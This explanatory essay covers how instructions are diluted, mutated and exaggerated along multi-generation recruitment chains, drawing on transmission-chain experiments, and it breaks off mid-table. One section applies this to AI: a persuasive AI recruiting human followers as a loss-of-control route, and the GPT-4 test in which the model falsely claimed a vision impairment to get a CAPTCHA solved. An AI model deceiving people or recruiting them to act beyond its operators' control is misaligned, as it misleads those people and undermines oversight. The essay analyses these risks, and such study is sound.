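# Loss of message fidelity and control along multi-generation recruitment chains

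## Recruitment chains, fidelity and control

In a recruitment chain, one party recruits people, who then recruit others, and so on. Churches, political parties, armed groups, direct-selling companies and volunteer programmes have all grown this way, and once such a group is large, most of its members have joined through someone other than its founder. The originator is the person, organisation or AI system that starts the chain and whose goals and instructions the rest are supposed to carry out.

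In a hypothetical campaign to save a bus route, the organiser spends an hour persuading Ana to join. Ana recruits Ben, a colleague, over lunch, and Ben recruits his neighbour Chloe in a few minutes at the front gate. The organiser has never met Chloe and may not know that she exists. A person's generation is the number of recruitment steps between them and the originator, here the organiser, so Ana belongs to the first generation, Ben to the second and Chloe to the third. A handover occurs each time a recruiter passes the message to a recruit, so the message reaches Chloe after three handovers.

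Chloe has heard Ben's account of Ana's account, in which the case for the route may have shrunk to a complaint about the council. She may want something the organiser never offered, such as cheaper fares or Ben's good opinion. What she does will depend on what she has heard and what she wants, but also on many other things, including whether she has a free evening. She could write exactly the letter the organiser hoped for after hearing a garbled explanation, or understand the campaign as well as its founder does and never write a word.

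Fidelity and control are therefore separate properties of a chain. Fidelity is how closely what a recruit understands or practises matches what the originator meant. Control is the originator's power to get recruits to act as wanted, including on new instructions. Fidelity and goodwill together do not guarantee control, because a recruit's goodwill may be towards the recruiter rather than the originator. If Chloe does whatever Ben asks because she trusts him, Ben is the one with influence over her. The originator benefits from it only for as long as Ben wants the same things and passes the requests on.

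### Three aims

How much fidelity and control an originator needs depends on what the chain is for.

The least demanding aim is to get a single act done. The organiser wants Chloe to send one letter before a council vote on Friday. That instruction has to be passed on correctly through three handovers over a few days. Chloe has to get the addressee and the date right and care enough to spend twenty minutes on the letter, but she can be wrong about why the route matters, who runs the campaign and what it will ask for next.

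Keeping a fixed practice or belief alive is harder. Suppose the organiser wants every member to send a letter every month, for years, in support of the same policy. Chloe must now remember the practice, keep it up after the excitement has worn off, and teach it to the people she recruits. Her mistakes matter more, because her recruits will learn her version. But because the content is meant to stay the same, anyone who has the original text can compare later versions with it and correct them, even if the originator is absent or dead.

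Getting people to follow new instructions is the hardest of the three. If the council offers a compromise and the organiser accepts it, the letters should stop, but Chloe can't learn this from the original message, however well she remembers it. Somebody has to bring her the new instruction, and she has to believe that it is genuine and accept that a person she has never met is entitled to give it. She may also have to act against her reason for joining. If Ben recruited her with the promise that the campaign would never give up a single stop, then the better she has absorbed that promise, the more the order to settle will look to her like a betrayal. A group can even cite its creed as grounds for ignoring its founder, in which case high fidelity works against control.

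This ranking assumes that the acts are about equally demanding. A single dangerous or illegal act may well be harder to obtain than years of an easy habit. But for similarly demanding acts the order should hold, because each aim needs most of what the easier one needs, plus something more. Whether the message survived therefore depends on the aim, since a version that is adequate for Friday's letter may be useless for running a movement.

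### Trees and hubs

Ana, Ben and Chloe form a single line. When each person recruits several others, the line branches into a tree, and a recruit's instructions pass through everyone above them on the branch. The alternative is a hub, in which the originator reaches every recruit directly. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) draws the same contrast for online content. In a broadcast, many people receive an item from one source, while in viral spread each person passes it to only a few others, over many generations.

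A tree is attractive because it saves the originator work. Recruiting fourteen people through a hub takes the originator fourteen conversations. If each person in a tree recruits two others, the originator needs only two conversations, and the tree reaches fourteen people in three generations (two, then four, then eight).

| Fourteen recruits | Hub | Tree with two recruits each |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits the originator must persuade in person | 14 | 2 |
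| Recruits in generations 1, 2 and 3 | 14, 0, 0 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Average generation of a recruit | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average steps between any two people, originator included | 1.9 | 3.5 |

More than half of the people in this tree are in Chloe's generation, the newest. In any tree where each generation is twice the size of the last, the newest generation outnumbers all the earlier recruits combined. If each member recruits three people, the newest generation makes up about two thirds of the tree. Any change in messages and loyalties at the far end of such a tree therefore affects most of its members.

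The last row of the table is structural virality, a measure proposed by Goel and colleagues. It is the average distance between all pairs of people in the tree, which stays near 2 for a pure hub of any size and rises as a tree deepens. They rejected a simpler measure, the average distance from the source, because an item may pass along a long line of people and then reach a crowd through one late broadcaster. Nearly everybody is then far from the source, although a single person did nearly all the spreading. This is a defect in a measure of virality, but distance from the source is exactly what matters to an originator, and a late broadcaster is a real danger. If Ben has misunderstood the campaign and then addresses a meeting of a thousand people, he produces a thousand recruits who all hold the same wrong version and can confirm it to one another.

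Few real organisations are purely one or the other, and people may join by one route and get their later instructions by another. Ben recruited Chloe, so she will always be a third-generation recruit. But if she signs up to the organiser's mailing list, she also has direct contact, meaning communication with the originator that does not pass through her recruiter. She can then check what Ben told her, and the organiser can tell her about the compromise without relying on Ana or Ben, though she may still believe Ben over the organiser.

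Two quantities describe how a tree develops. Recruits per recruit, or *R*, is the average number of new people each recruit brings in; in the table it is 2. Handover fidelity, or *f*, is the probability that a faithful recruiter produces a faithful recruit, where "faithful" means faithful enough for the aim at hand. The two can vary independently. A campaign whose members promise newcomers whatever they would like to hear may have a high *R* and a low *f*, and it will look successful to outsiders.

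### How an instruction changes

Suppose the organiser told Ana, "Write to your councillor before Friday, politely, and ask for the evening buses to stay." The instruction can change in three ways before it reaches Chloe.

Dilution is the loss of parts of a message. Chloe hears "Write to your councillor about the buses", which contains no errors but omits the deadline, the tone and the request. Mutation is a change in content. Chloe hears that she should write politely to the bus company before Friday and ask for the evening buses to stay. This version is as detailed as the original, but her letter will go to the wrong place. Exaggeration makes the claims or demands of a message stronger. Chloe hears that the council plans to scrap every bus in town and that she must write daily until it backs down.

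The boundary between dilution and exaggeration is not always clear, because leaving out a qualification can make a message apply more widely. If the organiser asked people to write only if they use the evening bus, and Ben leaves out that condition, he has lost only a few words, but the request now applies to everybody.

Not every change harms the originator. Ana may well improve a clumsy appeal by shortening it. The same change can also help a single action but damage longer-term aims. Exaggeration, for example, might bring out more letter-writers for Friday but then leave the organiser with members who regard any compromise as treason.

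### Transmission chain experiments

Laboratory studies of such changes usually use a transmission chain, in which each participant's version of a message becomes the next participant's input. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compares the method to the game of broken telephone and uses a typical procedure. A participant reads a story of five or six sentences, for example about a disease outbreak in a named hospital, and then rewrites it from memory as if retelling it to a friend. The next participant sees only this rewritten text and does the same, and a third finishes the chain. Coders check each version for about ten items from the original, such as the name of the hospital, the number of cases and the likely source of infection. Fidelity is measured as the share of these items that remains at each position. Acerbi ran 120 chains for each of three stories, with 1,080 participants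 in all, and half of the chains used a version of the story that differed in one detail. If the two versions are retained to different degrees, that detail is the likely reason. Such comparisons have made the method useful for finding content biases, the tendency of people to pass on some sorts of information more readily than others. Mesoudi and Whiten single out this use in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*.

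Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, report the common criticism that people outside the laboratory learn repeatedly and from several others, whereas a participant in a linear chain sees one predecessor's work once. They accept this but defend the simple design because it lets an experimenter see the effect of one variable at a time. In group designs, participants can see what several others have chosen, and in some of these the experimenter replaces members from time to time to imitate turnover. Such a group is closer to a real movement, but it is harder to tell who learned what from whom.

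Acerbi raises two further difficulties. Participants in a chain generally cannot decline to pass the story on, but Ben could have said nothing to Chloe. The procedure also resembles speech, in which people have to attend, understand, remember and reproduce, whereas somebody who shares a post online sends an exact copy without doing any of this. Forwarding still does not solve the problem of fidelity, which concerns what the recipient understands and practises. If Ben forwards the organiser's own leaflet, Chloe receives every word of it, but Ben may not have understood the leaflet or even read it.

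A larger limitation for recruitment is that transmission chains measure only what happens to a text. Participants in Acerbi's chains did not have to hold any goal or obey anyone. They were also paid strangers, whereas recruits are usually friends or colleagues who chose to join. The experiments therefore provide evidence about fidelity, but evidence about control has to come from organisations and movements.

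### Why the question arises for AI

An AI system that can persuade people could in principle start a recruitment chain. Researchers have so far measured the persuasive power of AI, which is now considerable, almost entirely on the person in the conversation, who would be only the first recruit in a chain. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested attitudes before and after text conversations between strangers that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also gave participants decisions with money at stake, but they treat manipulation as "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning one between two parties. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, object that nearly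 all of the evidence comes from survey experiments in which researchers pay people to discuss a set topic. Their own study follows ordinary chatbot use for two months, but it still measures only each participant's own opinion.

An estimate of what a large campaign could achieve may also count the people its recruits bring in. If a system wins over a million people, each of them brings in two more, and each of those recruits does the same, the total after three generations is seven million. Counting all seven million as the system's followers assumes that the four million in the third generation, who are in Chloe's position, still want what the system wants and would do what it asked. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an openly speculative essay from the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that builds a movement of this general kind, in which successful followers attract more followers, but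 it doesn't estimate how many the AI could direct.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system. One is "unauthorized resource acquisition", which includes "recruiting human assistance through manipulation". The report follows military intelligence in using "indicator" for a theoretical behaviour to watch for and "indication" for a documented instance. The "control" in its title is operators' control over the AI system, whereas the control of an AI that started a recruitment chain would be its power over its recruits. That power could help to undermine the operators' control.

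They do cite, under the heading of deception, a case of an AI obtaining human help. When the Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's model GPT-4 before its release, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It hired a worker through the errand service TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This example involves only one first-generation recruit, who performed a single act.

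## What a message loses when it is retold

Before Chloe can act on the organiser's request, Ben has to pay attention while Ana explains it, remember it until he next sees Chloe, and recall each part while talking to her at the gate. Chloe then has to take in what he says. Part of the message can be lost at any of these steps. Derex and colleagues similarly distinguish between attention, recall and the choice to pass something on in transmission chains. The remedy depends on which step fails. A leaflet in Ben's pocket makes up for a poor memory, but not if he never thinks to take it out.

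Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, began the experimental study of retelling. In *Remembering* (1932) he described serial reproduction, which later developed into the transmission chain method. The stories his participants wrote out from memory became shorter, and names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings. It is impossible to tell from the written versions alone whether someone forgot a missing name or just didn't think to write it down.

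### Forgetting

Hospital handovers, in which doctors going off shift describe their patients to the doctors replacing them, show how much a message can lose when it is retold. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* summarises a simulation that Bhabra published in 2007, in which junior doctors passed on 20 facts about each of 12 fictional patients. After five handovers by speech alone, six of the 240 facts (2.5%) remained. If each handover lost the same share, slightly under half of the facts survived each one, and about 11% reached the third listener. When the receiving doctors took notes, 85% of the facts survived all five handovers, and with a typed sheet 99% did. An earlier study of nurses found high losses even with note-taking, so the benefit of notes probably depends largely on who takes them.

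A request made at a garden gate is three or four sentences long, not 240 facts, so Ben should be able to remember it. He still may not repeat all of it.

### Forecasts passed on by voice message

The most detailed evidence on a single retelling comes from *Lost in Transmission* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2024), a set of experiments with more than 5,000 participants. An expanded version followed in 2025 under the title *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*. The latest version (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2026), still a working paper, keeps the main finding and adds that the losses make listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient.

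In the main experiment, 540 Americans listened to two spoken forecasts of about a minute each, one about house prices in a city and one about a retailer's revenue. The researchers hid the names, New York and Walmart, so that people would have to rely on what they heard. Each participant then recorded voice messages passing the forecasts on. One in ten became eligible for a $20 bonus, and their chance of winning it rose the closer their message came to changing listeners' beliefs as much as the original did. This gave participants a reason to be faithful that people telling a story to a friend may not have.

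The researchers varied the level of the forecast in the original recordings, meaning whether it predicted a rise or a fall, and its reliability, meaning how far a listener should trust it. Some pairs of recordings differed only in phrases such as "definitely" or "possibly" and in how confident the speaker claimed to be. In other pairs, the speaker of the unreliable version also stumbled, cited poor sources and admitted to having no relevant credentials. A further 1,510 people heard either an original or somebody's retelling, then reported what they thought the forecaster had predicted and how likely the forecast was to be roughly right.

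Graeber and colleagues measured loss by how much less these beliefs responded to the original message after a retelling. Among people who heard the originals, switching from a low forecast to a high one moved beliefs about the level by 1.37 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a unit for the spread of people's answers). Among those who heard a retelling, the same switch moved beliefs by 0.88. The paper gives the loss as about 34%, though these rounded figures give 1 − 0.88/1.37, or about 36%. For reliability, the corresponding effect fell from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of about 91%, so after one retelling listeners still had a fair idea of what the forecaster had predicted but almost no idea how reliable it was.

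The recordings show the same pattern. Depending on who coded them, between 87% and 95% of the retellings stated the level, while only 30% to 45% contained anything about reliability. Even among retellings of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, the coders agreed on a mention of reliability in only about a fifth, so brevity was not the cause. Speakers used the extra words mostly to give arguments for the forecast.

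Retelling made reliable forecasts seem less reliable and unreliable ones seem more reliable. People who heard the original forecasts changed their own expectations about twice as much after a reliable one as after an unreliable one. Those who heard a retelling changed theirs by about the same amount in either case.

### Why the speakers left it out

Participants in a study by Graeber and colleagues rated reliability almost as useful for winning the bonus as the level (68% against 71%), so people do not seem to omit it because they think it unimportant. Paying explicitly and equally for both kinds of information still left a large difference. People also did not find reliability harder to put into words. In a separate experiment, 97 participants chose which of the two their bonus would depend on, and 62% chose reliability.

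The speakers still remembered how reliable the forecasts were, so forgetting doesn't explain the loss of that information either. After recording their messages, they could tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones as well as listeners who had just heard the originals. When the researchers compared the beliefs of people who heard the retold messages with the speakers' own beliefs, instead of with those of people who had heard the originals, the loss was still 87% for reliability but only 7% for the level. The two kinds of information therefore seem to be lost at different steps. Most of the loss for the level happened before the speakers recorded their messages, in what they understood or remembered, while reliability was lost because they didn't mention it.

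Graeber and colleagues conclude that people fail to think of reliability during the effort of speaking. Recording a message is closer to free recall, in which a person has to produce the material unprompted, than to cued recall, in which a question prompts a particular memory. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the equal pay and added reminders. Before each recording, participants had to tick both level and reliability as things to pass on, and large red text on the recording page repeated the point.

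| Version of the experiment | Loss of level | Loss of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 34% | 91% |
| Forecasts with numbers ("8%", "90% confident") | 13% | 89% |
| Explicit, equal pay for both | 40% | 65% |
| Explicit, equal pay plus reminders | 53% | 39% |

With the reminders, nearly 80% of messages mentioned reliability, and the gap between the two losses closed and even reversed. But listeners also learned less about what the forecast predicted, possibly because talk of reliability displaced it. An originator who used reminders to control the message would have to accept a similar trade-off, and recruiters would need to see the reminder while they spoke.

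One reason reliability is slow to come to mind may be that people rarely ask about it. Graeber and colleagues used a language model to search a large collection of recorded British conversations and found 70,974 questions, of which 102 explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Another reason may be that phrases such as "maybe" and "I'm quite sure" are so similar that speakers have trouble remembering which one went with a particular claim. In the same conversations, expressions of reliability resembled one another about 40% more than statements of substance did. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the experiment with reminders, because nobody varied the questions or the wording.

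### What the listener takes in

Even the retellings that mentioned reliability lost about 70% of the information about it. A speaker who heard several signs of doubt might pass on only one, and a listener may not give a single sign much weight.

Graeber and colleagues offer a simple model of what happens next. A listener starts with a default belief about how reliable such forecasts usually are, and moves from it towards what the original conveyed:

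*belief after retelling = default + w × (original − default)*

The weight *w* falls as the retelling becomes noisier, from 1 when nothing is lost to 0 when the listener learns nothing from the message. The main experiment implies a *w* of about 0.66 for the level and 0.09 for reliability. The model explains why the loss ran in both directions, since confident and doubtful originals both move towards the same default. The researchers allow that listeners may instead find the message hard to interpret and give up.

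Hospital handovers again give some idea of how much of the loss is due to the listener. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* (2025) tested what doctors remembered 15 minutes after an emergency crew had briefed them. They recalled an average of 7.6 key pieces of information before the hospital introduced a structured format for the briefing, and 8.85 by the end of the trial. Doctors also tended to remember more when the crew passed on more, but the correlation was only 0.39, so a fuller briefing did not guarantee better recall.

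### How far one person's judgement spreads

Graeber and colleagues studied one retelling, but Chloe is three handovers from the organiser. If every handover kept the same shares of information as the first, the third listener would receive about 29% of the information about the level and less than 0.1% of the information about reliability. It is not known whether losses compound this evenly. The parts that survive a first retelling may well be the easiest to pass on again.

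Chloe can also understand Ben perfectly and still not be persuaded. Moussaïd, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Reach and speed of judgment propagation in the laboratory*, tested how far a judgement travels when people are free to ignore it. They ran 20 chains of six people. Each person saw 50 dots moving on a screen and estimated the direction in which some of them were drifting together. The first person in each chain had an easy version of the task and the other five had a hard one. In each round, these five made an estimate, saw the final estimate of the person just ahead of them, and could revise their own before the person behind saw it. The screen then showed the right answer, so over 15 rounds people could learn whether their neighbour was worth copying.

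The researchers scored influence by accuracy. A score of 0 meant a person's errors were as large as people normally made on the hard version, and a score of 1 meant they were as small as on the easy one. The first person's influence reached the next person in line after two rounds, the second after four and the third after about eight. It rarely reached the fourth or fifth. Chloe holds the same place in her own chain as the third person, the last one the influence regularly reached.

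According to a computer model that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the behaviour of pairs, two habits stopped the organiser's judgement from spreading further. People copied imprecisely, which alone would have let the judgement travel about ten steps. They also counted a neighbour's errors about twice as heavily as their own, and together these habits cut the range to three or four steps. The delays build on one another. Until Ana comes to share the organiser's judgement, she performs badly, and Ben, who is watching her, thinks less of her. She then needs a run of good rounds to regain his confidence, and meanwhile Chloe is forming a low opinion of Ben. In the simulations, each further step took almost three times as long as the one before, and after 100 rounds the influence had not spread much beyond the fourth person.

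In some respects, the experiment made influence easier to pass on than it is in real recruitment. The person at the head of the chain really was better at the task, and everyone saw the right answer after each round, whereas Ben may never find out whether the organiser was right about the council. But each participant had only one source, which made influence harder to pass on. Derex and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned better from two demonstrators than from two lessons with the same one, so Chloe might be easier to convince if Ana spoke to her as well. Moussaïd and colleagues point out that choices between a few visible options, such as whether to adopt a product, can spread much more widely than judgements that vary by degree. The distance of three comes from one task and shouldn't be treated as a law. If it carries over at all, "sign the petition" should travel further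 than a considered view of when signing is wise.

### A sample instruction

Suppose that the organiser gives Ana an instruction with four parts: a goal, a condition, an exception and a degree of certainty.

| Part | What the organiser says | What Chloe may hear |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get councillors to save the evening buses | Get councillors to save the evening buses |
| Condition | Write only once the new timetable is out | Write |
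| Exception | Don't write to Councillor Hale, who is negotiating for us | Write to any councillor |
| Certainty | The vote is probably on Friday, but nobody has confirmed it | The vote is on Friday |

The right-hand column is an inference. Only its last row resembles anything that Graeber and colleagues tested, and they tested forecasts, which nobody had to carry out. But conditions and exceptions, like expressions of doubt, often depend on small, interchangeable words such as "only" and "unless". And when Chloe asks the obvious question, "What do you want me to do?", Ben can easily state the goal and leave out its limits.

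Graeber and colleagues also describe cases outside the laboratory in which messages lost their caveats. The "4% rule" for retirement savings comes from a 1994 paper whose author warned that the data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from. He later expressed surprise at how quickly people dropped his caveats. A study by RAND, a US research institute, found that the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons "contained several qualifiers that were dropped" from its executive summary. Graeber and colleagues chose these anecdotes to illustrate their thesis, but both concern messages with serious consequences.

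A transmission chain experiment by Mesoudi and Whiten, summarised in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, gives some support to the idea that the goal survives retelling. Participants passed on descriptions of everyday events, written as small actions such as opening a door and taking a seat at a table. As the descriptions moved down the chain, people replaced these details with the purpose behind them, such as going to a restaurant, although the original text had never mentioned it. They could do this because everybody knows what a visit to a restaurant involves. Chloe can similarly guess why a bus campaign wants letters, but such knowledge would not help preserve a goal that she could not have guessed.

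There are reasons to expect Ben to do better than the table suggests, although nobody is paying him to be accurate. The exception about Councillor Hale involves a person and a story, so it is far more distinctive than a "probably", though Bartlett's results suggest her name is unlikely to survive. Chloe can also ask questions, unlike the listeners in the experiments, and someone about to write a letter has good reason to ask who should get it.

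If the table is right, Chloe receives a short, clear instruction that is easy to follow but does harm. She writes too early and may annoy the councillor the campaign most needs. Each omission removed a limit, so by following the diluted version she does more than the organiser wanted. The organiser would also struggle to signal priorities. If "you must" and "if you have time" fade as "definitely" and "possibly" did, both will reach Chloe as the same plain request. That is tolerable when the aim is a single letter and an unwanted one does little harm. It is much worse when the plan depends on people waiting, stopping or leaving somebody alone, because Chloe could wreck it while believing she had done exactly what the organiser asked.

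## Why retold messages are exaggerated and drift toward what people already believe

Retellers add to a message as well as losing parts of it. If Ben has forgotten why the campaign wants letters, he probably won't admit it to Chloe, but will give her a reason that sounds right to him based on what he already believes about councils and campaigns. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) recounts how Bartlett saw this in his chains. Participants drew an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl from memory, each working from the previous person's drawing, and by the end of the chain the owl had become a cat. English-speaking participants who retold a Native American story replaced its supernatural details with things more familiar to them.

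Filling gaps in this way explains why a message might come to resemble its audience's beliefs, but not why it sometimes ends up stronger than anything the audience believed at the start.

### A warning passed along fifteen chains

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how people pass on a warning about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute. They ran 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six press articles for and against triclosan, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on. Listeners could ask questions, so the procedure resembles Ana's lunch with Ben more than most transmission chains do.

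The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through the conversations. In one chain that they describe in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces and the second repeated 13 of them. Three reached the end, all distorted, along with two that participants had added on the way. Across all 15 chains, the losses were heaviest at the first two positions, after which each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each handover. The researchers found no significant difference between kinds of information, so a short message may just be easier to remember than 18 minutes of reading.

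The chains also diverged. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding. Members on distant branches of a recruitment tree could similarly end up campaigning about different issues under the same name.

The impression that triclosan was dangerous lasted much better than the facts. Coders marked every sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral. Both alarming and reassuring sentences became rarer along the chain, but the reassuring ones disappeared faster. In the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the alarming statements and 11% of the reassuring ones remain by the tenth person. The "amplification" in the paper's title therefore means that alarming statements made up a growing share of the message, even though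 their number fell.

Speakers tilted the message towards their own view. Those who rated triclosan as more dangerous tended to leave out more of the reassuring statements, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved towards the tone of what they heard. On the fitted line, each extra unit of distance between the message and a listener's earlier opinion added 0.45 units to the change in that opinion.

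Moussaïd and colleagues say that the perception of risk travels with "higher fidelity" than the content. That description is generous, because part of the alarm came from the participants themselves, and the researchers accept that the original message eventually had a negligible effect on people's judgements. An originator who finds third-generation recruits worried about the right subject could easily make the same mistake and take credit for a worry the recruits already had.

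### How a slight lean can become an extreme one

To see where this process leads, Moussaïd and colleagues built a simulation in which a message is a collection of alarming and reassuring statements. Its tone, σ, is the share that are alarming. A listener starts with a view α₀ between 0 (no danger) and 1 (extreme danger), and hearing the message changes it to

*α = α₀ + s × (σ − α₀)*

where *s* is the strength of influence, which they estimated at 0.45. The listener then retells the message with small random changes. With probability α they add an alarming statement, and otherwise they drop one. For reassuring statements the probabilities are reversed. (The paper prints this rule the other way round, but its results make sense only in this form.)

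Suppose everyone in the chain starts at 0.65, slightly inclined to see danger, and the original message has ten statements of each kind. The first listener moves to 0.58. They are then somewhat more likely to add an alarming statement than to drop one, so the second listener probably hears a slightly more alarming message and ends up slightly more alarmed. This drift continues even after the message matches the speaker's own view, because somebody at 0.65 who hears a message that is 65% alarming is still more likely to add an alarming statement than to drop one. If the chain is long enough, the message will usually become entirely alarming and leave each new listener at about 0.81, well above where everyone started.

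The original message can still make a difference. In the same group, a message in which less than about a third of the statements are alarming tends to become more reassuring, because it pulls listeners below 0.5 before they retell it. The model pushes every message towards alarm, however reassuring it was at first, only when people start above about 0.91. When both the message and the group were neutral, random changes could push the simulated chains to either extreme.

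The model is a poor guide to what Chloe will hear because the extremes take many retellings to develop and the speed of the tilt depends on the message's length. The tilt was visible after ten retellings and very strong after 50, but in the example above the expected message after three is only about 53% alarming. Short messages tilt faster because each added statement changes them more. If the original has two statements of each kind, the same calculation gives about 65% after three retellings, so a message that has already lost most of its content is easier to exaggerate.

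The direction of the simulated drift also depends on a drop in ratings that the model leaves out. In the experiment, people's ratings fell by 0.14 on average even when the message matched their earlier view, possibly because the first questionnaire asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally and the second about triclosan. If the model included this drop, the first listener in the example would end up at 0.44 instead of 0.58, and the message would drift towards reassurance. The simulation is therefore better evidence that small leanings can grow than of which way a given message will drift.

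### The pull of prior belief

Xu and Griffiths offer a simpler account, in which a message moves towards what people already believe and then stops. They treat remembering as a problem of inference. A person has only a noisy impression of what they saw or heard, and also has a prior, meaning an expectation formed by earlier experience. The best guess combines the two. If *x₀* is the original message, expressed as a number, and *m* is the average of the prior, then the expected result of one retelling is

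*x₁ = λx₀ + (1 − λ)m*

The weight λ is 1/(1 + noise variance/prior variance). It is close to 1 when people hear clearly and have few expectations, and close to 0 when the message is garbled or they are already sure what it will be. Subtracting *m* from both sides gives *x₁ − m = λ(x₀ − m)*, so each retelling multiplies the distance between the message and the prior by λ. After *n* retellings the expected message is

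*m + λⁿ(x₀ − m)*

In the model of lost reliability, a listener's belief fell back towards a default. The same kind of blending happens here, but it repeats along the chain.

| Retellings | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 13% | 34% | 73% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 35% |

The table gives the share of the original difference that remains. With λ at 0.7, about 34% remains after three retellings. Suppose a campaign's demands run from 0 (a polite letter) to 10 (blocking the bus depot). The organiser's message is a 2, and people in the town expect such campaigns to be about a 6. On average, the message becomes 3.2 after one retelling, 4.0 after two and 4.6 after three, when it is closer to the town's expectation than to what the organiser said. If the organiser had called for a blockade, at 10, the message would have fallen to an average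 of 7.4 after three retellings.

The formula assumes that all the retellers share one prior and give it the same weight, that each hears only the person before, and that the message varies along a single dimension. It also assumes that errors don't favor either direction and that nobody has a motive to distort the message. Xu and Griffiths further assume that priors and errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The formula predicts an average, so any one chain can differ greatly from it.

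Their test met these conditions almost perfectly because the material passed along was nothing like a real message. They trained two groups of students to recognise fish from a fish farm. The fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw fish for half a second at a time and adjusted the width of another fish on the screen to match. The next student had to reproduce those widths. Both chains began with the same range of fish, and the first students' answers averaged about 4.2 cm. After 18 students, the average was 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrower fish and 3.68 cm in the other.

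The chains separated in the direction of the training, as predicted, but both groups ended well below the widths that the students had learned. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already expect fish to be narrow, and chains of untrained students did settle at 3.54 cm. A mixture of that expectation and the training would explain the wide-fish group, but not the narrow-fish group, which finished at 3.20 cm, below both the untrained chains and the width its students had learned. The formula seems to predict the pull towards prior belief correctly, but it doesn't fully predict where the chains end.

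The prior can have more than one centre. In another experiment, students learned that red fish were narrow and blue fish were wide, then reproduced grey ones. For about half of the students, the answers settled around two widths. Similarly, if people in the town know campaigns as either polite residents' associations or angry protests, a message that starts between the two may well turn into one or the other.

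### When the retellers disagree

Recruits in the same chain rarely share one prior. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have different expectations but the same λ of 0.7, Chloe's version after three blending steps is a weighted average of the organiser's message (34%), Ana's expectation (15%), Ben's (21%) and her own (30%). Later recruits' expectations have more weight because fewer retellings dilute them.

The weights change a great deal if one person is stubborn. If Ben has a λ of 0.1, he hardly listens to Ana. His expectation then makes up 63% of what reaches Chloe, and the organiser's share falls to 5%, however well Chloe listens.

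Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated longer chains of this sort in *When extremists win*. Each simulated learner saw ten sentences in an invented language, estimated how often a grammatical rule applied, and produced ten sentences for the next learner. Half the learners weakly expected the rule to apply in 67% of cases, and half firmly expected about 9%. The average expectation was 38%, but the chains settled at 27%. In a more extreme case, 95% of the learners had no leaning and 5% were almost certain that the rule always applied. The average expectation was about 52%, but the chains followed the rule nearly 80% of the time, because the learners with no leaning learned from the almost certain ones, who learned almost nothing from them.

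The result depends on all the zealots being on one side. Navarro states this condition in the lecture slides *Cultural transmission* and adds that it is "pretty hard to say how well this generalises to real life". One reason for doubt is that the simulated learners had to learn from whoever came before them, whereas Ben might avoid a zealot or decline to repeat what one told him.

Navarro and colleagues also show how a chain of ordinary people can end up more extreme than its prior. Twelve jurors vote in turn on a notepad, and each can see the previous juror's vote from the marks left on the paper. Each juror leans 60% towards the plaintiff and treats the previous vote as strong new evidence, although the previous juror sat through the same trial. The chance of a vote for the plaintiff rises to about 67% by the twelfth juror, and in most runs the whole jury votes the same way. The jurors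 have counted the same evidence twice. Chloe would make the same mistake if she heard about the council's plans from Ben and from another of Ana's recruits, and concluded that two people had confirmed them.

Someone who can see what everyone thinks can counteract this. In *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling* (2022), an algorithm estimated each participant's bias and used the estimates to choose which judgements the next wave would see. Networks that the researchers had biased towards opposite answers moved closer to agreement. An originator who hears only from first-generation recruits couldn't do the same.

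### Which versions get passed on

A message can change across a movement even if nobody distorts it. Suppose Ben hears a calm account of the bus cuts from Ana and a frightening one from a colleague, each repeating someone else word for word. If he remembers only the frightening one, or thinks only that one is worth mentioning, he passes it on to Chloe. This is selection among versions, and a small advantage in being remembered or retold can matter a lot when it recurs in every generation.

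To test for such an advantage, Acerbi varied one detail in each of the three stories passed along his three-person chains. The detail was either neutral or, depending on the story, negative, disgusting or threatening. The hospital outbreak, for instance, came either from people touching each other or from contaminated faeces in the toilets. He then showed the same stories to another 1,200 people and asked whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large network such as Reddit or with friends on their favourite social media.

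| Detail in the story | Retelling, whole story | Retelling, that detail alone | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Advantage | Advantage | Advantage | Advantage |
| Disgusting | No difference | Advantage | Disadvantage | No difference |
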